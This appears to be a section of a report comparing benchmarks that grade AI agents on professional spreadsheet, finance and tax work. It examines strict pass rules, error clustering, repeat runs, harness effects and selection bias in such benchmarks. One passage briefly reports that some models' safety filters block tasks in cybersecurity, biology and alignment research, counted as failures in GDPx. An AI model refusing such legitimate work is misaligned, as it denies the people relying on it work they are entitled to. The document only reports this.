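An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one point in its average score, but its pass rate under the strict rule more than doubles. A sudden jump on a strict benchmark can therefore come from a small gain in reliability.

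Real errors are not independent. An agent that opens the wrong filing may get thirty numbers wrong in one file and make no mistakes in its others. For a given average score, this clustering raises the pass rate. Suppose an agent averages 95% on 100 tasks with 100 criteria each. It passes no tasks if it misses five criteria in every file, but it passes 95 tasks if it delivers 95 perfect files and five empty ones.

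Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* shows how strong the clustering can be. Its agents operate ordinary programs and websites, and each task has about 27 checkpoints. Claude Opus 5 earned 77.7% of the credit on average. If the checkpoints were independent and worth the same amount, it would have completed about 0.1% of the tasks, but it completed 44.3%. On the tasks it didn't complete, it earned about 60% of the credit.

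### Points for doing nothing

Average scores have the opposite fault, because an agent can earn many points without doing the work. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that submitting the MBABench-2.0 input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%, because the workbook already has tidy sheets, labelled assumptions and the task instructions, and many of the criteria concern structure and format. The benchmark gives less weight to nine criteria that an agent can largely meet by keeping existing content, but the unchanged workbook's score is still high.

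On a scale that starts at about 50, a score of 90.1 means that the agent made roughly 80% of the possible improvement. Small differences between high scores can be easier to judge by the points lost. Fable 5.1 lost 13.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting, where it scored 86.9, and 9.9 points at its highest, where it scored 90.1, which is about a quarter fewer.

Rubrics that penalise errors have the same problem. One criterion in the spreadsheet benchmark GDP.xlsx is to avoid giving amounts in pounds instead of dollars, so an answer with no amounts meets it. By the benchmark's classification, a blank answer would meet 263 of the 791 criteria, or a third. It would still fail every task because every rubric also requires at least one fact or a complete list.

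### Three bars and their results

In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) use the strictest rule and pass an attempt only if it meets every criterion. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and expert labour to AI developers. The benchmark has 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each about one workbook or data file, and the rubrics average 11 criteria. Only the agent's written answer is graded, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can understand a spreadsheet, not whether it can build one.

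In one task, the agent has to list leases on which a rent discount is ending or the tenant has a usable right to leave early. Nine leases qualify. Muse Spark 1.3 found the six with discounts and included no wrong ones, but it missed the three that qualify only because the tenant can leave. Those three were on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of them.

The attempt failed. An average score would have given it credit for finding two thirds of the leases with no false entries. But a landlord who used the list to forecast rent would count on income from three tenants who may leave, and couldn't tell this from the answer. Strict grading suits such questions because the reader can't see what is missing, but it is harder to defend when the fault is visible and quick to fix.

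Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, passing 38.3% of attempts, and the median among 20 configurations was 19.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 30.3%, but with only 70 tasks, chance could explain much of the gap. Two features of the method also affect these figures:

- Attempts that exceed the one-hour limit don't count, although a colleague who never answered would have failed.
- Garre and colleagues don't report how often their judge agrees with experts. If it raised false alarms on 2% of met criteria, independently of each other, it would fail about one perfect answer in five.

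Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is slightly less strict. Its tax edition contains 50 assignments, such as preparing a return or advising a client, and an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate at 10.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%.

A 95% rule allows five unmet criteria out of 100 and one out of 20, but none in a rubric with fewer than 20. It also counts all unmet criteria equally. One client in the benchmark moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To get a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. Both dates qualify, but she could lose the tax break if the sale is delayed past August 2027.

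GPT-6 Astra never mentioned that deadline in five attempts, while Opus mentioned it every time. An answer that omits the deadline could still pass if only one criterion covers it and the rubric is long enough. A benchmark can avoid this by naming criteria that an answer must meet to pass, as MBABench-2.0 does for correct results.

GDPx mixes several kinds of grading. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced it in *GDPx* for the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. The best model at its launch in early November 2026, Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4% on the 206 tasks.

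Finance and legal tasks in GDPx are all-or-nothing by default, and at launch almost every model scored zero on them. Those zeros don't show which models came closer to passing, so SemiAnalysis also publishes a version with partial credit for these two fields. That version leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, where some models' safety filters block the work. In the main score, a refusal counts the same as a failed attempt. That is fair for a laboratory choosing a tool, but it makes the 19.3% a poor measure of the model's ability.

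How much strict grading lowers scores also depends on the rubric. Requiring a perfect answer lowers results by only 11 to 13 points on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, compared with 33 points for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0.

### Running the same task again

GPT-5.4 mostly passed the same tasks in each of its three runs of *BankerToolBench*. It passed 16% of the tasks in an average run, and 13% of them in all three. If every attempt had an independent 16% chance of passing, it would have passed only about 0.4% of the tasks (0.16³) in all three runs.

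The two figures can also be used to estimate how many tasks GPT-5.4 passed at least once. Three runs of 100 tasks at a 16% pass rate produce about 48 passes. The 13 tasks it passed every time account for 39 of these. The other nine passes came from tasks it passed once or twice, so there are between five and nine such tasks. GPT-5.4 therefore passed between about 18 and 22 tasks at least once and failed the rest in all three runs.

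This consistency is fairly good news for a bank, which could delegate the few kinds of work the agent does reliably, if it can identify them in advance. But some of the consistency may come from the grading. For example, the rubric for the Uber valuation may reject a defensible growth forecast, and if so, it will reject that forecast on every run.

Success is less repeatable in APEX-Accounting, where Mercor ran each model eight times on 160 tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 fully solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model. No model solved more than 2.6% of them on all eight runs, so Muse Spark failed at least once on almost nine in ten of the tasks it solved at least once. Part of the difference from BankerToolBench is that succeeding eight times in a row is harder than succeeding three times.

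A high pass@8 is useful only if there is a way to pick out a successful attempt. In programming, automatic tests can often do that. An accountant with eight versions of the month's accounts would have to check them all, which could take longer than preparing the accounts herself.

Many benchmarks run each agent only once per task because runs are expensive. Poeltl and colleagues chose to test more agents instead of repeating runs.

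### Why the harness matters more in some results

BankerToolBench compares three open-source harnesses, OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9% and 53.2% in all three, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5% and 56.7%. The harness had a much larger effect on speed. GPT-5.2 took about 30 minutes per task in OpenHands and 16 in OpenCode, where it also scored slightly higher.

GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of MBABench-2.0 tasks in Codex, twice the 7.9% it passed in ChatGPT, according to Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

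Much of the contrast probably comes from comparing an average score with a pass rate. Poeltl and colleagues found that numerical accuracy was largely stable across the commercial harnesses. Leading models had about the same accuracy and scores in coding tools as in the vendors' own apps, but not always the same pass rate. A small difference in how a model builds a workbook can change whether it passes. Astra sometimes built timelines of fixed length in ChatGPT, but not in Codex. If the workbook already has another ultra important violation, a fixed timeline lowers its score by only a few points but makes it fail.

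The harnesses also differ more in MBABench-2.0 than in BankerToolBench. The three in BankerToolBench are general frameworks that gave the agent the same installed software and data tools. Codex and ChatGPT, used in MBABench-2.0, are finished products with their own hidden instructions, settings and ways of handling files. Poeltl and colleagues don't try to separate the effects of these differences.

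Chance may also have affected the gap between 15.8% and 7.9%, which is the difference between 16 tasks and 8, with one attempt at each. Repeated runs might shrink or widen it.

In APEX-Accounting, a harness designed for accounting raised the share of criteria met by only 1.2 points on average. This is consistent with the idea that averages hide harness effects, but doesn't prove it. Publishing pass rates for the same runs, in both APEX-Accounting and BankerToolBench, would help show whether they do.

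### Which tasks get in, and who builds them

Each GDP.xlsx task started from a piece of work that leading models had failed to do for the task's writer. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks for GDPx that models solve less than 20% of the time. Rogo chose its BigFinanceBench questions in a similar way.

Benchmark designers have a good reason to choose hard tasks, because a benchmark on which every model scores 95% can't distinguish the next model from the last one. But low scores on a benchmark built this way are partly a result of that choice.

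A benchmark built only from tasks that current agents fail exaggerates both their weakness and their later progress. Suppose an agent can handle 90 of the 100 requests an office gets in a week. On a benchmark made from the other ten, it scores zero. A later agent that can also handle five of those ten scores 50%, although the share of the office's requests that AI can handle has risen only from 90% to 95%.

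Luck adds to this, because an agent that succeeds half the time will fail some tasks on the attempt used for selection and then do better on them when retested, even if it has not improved.

BankerToolBench is less exposed to this problem because its mix of tasks follows a survey of how bankers spend their time.

Many of these benchmarks also come from companies that profit from the weaknesses the benchmarks measure. Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake AI all supply experts or training data to AI developers, and 14 specialised data companies helped SemiAnalysis make the GDPx tasks. A low score suggests that developers need more expert data. *BankerToolBench*, for example, concludes that models could improve significantly if trained on data specific to investment banking.

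This doesn't make the results wrong. The same business gives these companies access to professionals whom few universities could afford, and AI developers would soon notice if the tasks were unfair. Other benchmark builders also have a stake in the results. OpenAI created GDPval and sells models that do well on it. OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund MBABench-2.0, on which their own models did poorly.

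How much outsiders can check matters more. Anyone can inspect the tasks and rubrics of BankerToolBench and MBABench-2.0. Surge AI has published 3 of the 70 GDP.xlsx tasks and kept the rest private so that developers can't train on them. This protects the scores, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the other 67 tasks for mistakes.

Independent testing solves only part of this problem. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs Surge AI's similar benchmark for PDF documents, and its *GDP.pdf Benchmark* reports that the best model meets every criterion on 33.4% of tasks. This shows that low pass rates don't depend on Surge AI running the tests. But the tasks and criteria are still Surge AI's, so a flawed criterion would lower both companies' results.

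### The benchmarks side by side

The table below gives the best recent result for each benchmark except GDPx, which is omitted because its fields and grading vary so much. The SpreadsheetBench figure comes from Ma and colleagues' website, the Agents' Last Exam figure from Snorkel AI, and the chess-style rating from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*.

| Benchmark | Deliverable | Grader | Bar | Human baseline | Latest result |
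|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | edited workbook | program | values match | 62% to 71% on 50 tasks | 70.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | files from professional software | mostly programs | full credit | not given | 47.5%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GDPval | documents, slides, workbooks | experts | wins or ties against a professional | the professional's file | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | same as GDPval | language models | none (rating) | none in this version | 1866, Claude Opus 5.5 |
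| Remote Labor Index | freelance projects | people | a reasonable client would accept it | 100% by definition | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 |
| Finch | mostly workbooks | people | no critical error | not given | 38.4%, GPT-5.1 Pro (2025) |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | mostly short messages | judge | every criterion | not given | 84.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| BankerToolBench | workbooks, slides, reports | agentic judge | 80% of the points | not given | 16%, GPT-5.4 (April 2026) |
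| FrontierFinance | workbooks, slides | people | none (average score) | 77.2% on ten tasks | 70.9%, GPT-5.4 (April 2026) |
| MBABench-2.0 | workbook | program and agentic judge | correct answers, few violations | none, by choice | 15.8%, GPT-6 Astra |
| BigFinanceBench | short answer and trajectory | two judges | none (average score) | not given | 67.1% (August 2026) |
| GDP.xlsx | written answer | agentic judge | every criterion | not given | 38.3%, Gemini 4 Argon |
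| DAYJOB: Tax | returns, workpapers, advice | rubric | 95% of criteria | not given | 10.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

Benchmarks with the same passing rule can differ greatly in difficulty. APEX-Agents and GDP.xlsx both require an agent to meet every criterion, but the best result is 84.2% on APEX-Agents and 38.3% on GDP.xlsx. An APEX-Agents task has about four criteria, and a GDP.xlsx task has about 11. If criteria were independent, an agent that met each one about 96% of the time would pass about 84% of tasks with four criteria but only about 62% of tasks with 11. On this rough calculation, the longer rubric accounts for almost half of the gap.

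The dates matter as well. GPT-5.4's 16% on BankerToolBench and GPT-6 Astra's 15.8% on MBABench-2.0 look alike, but the models are several releases apart.
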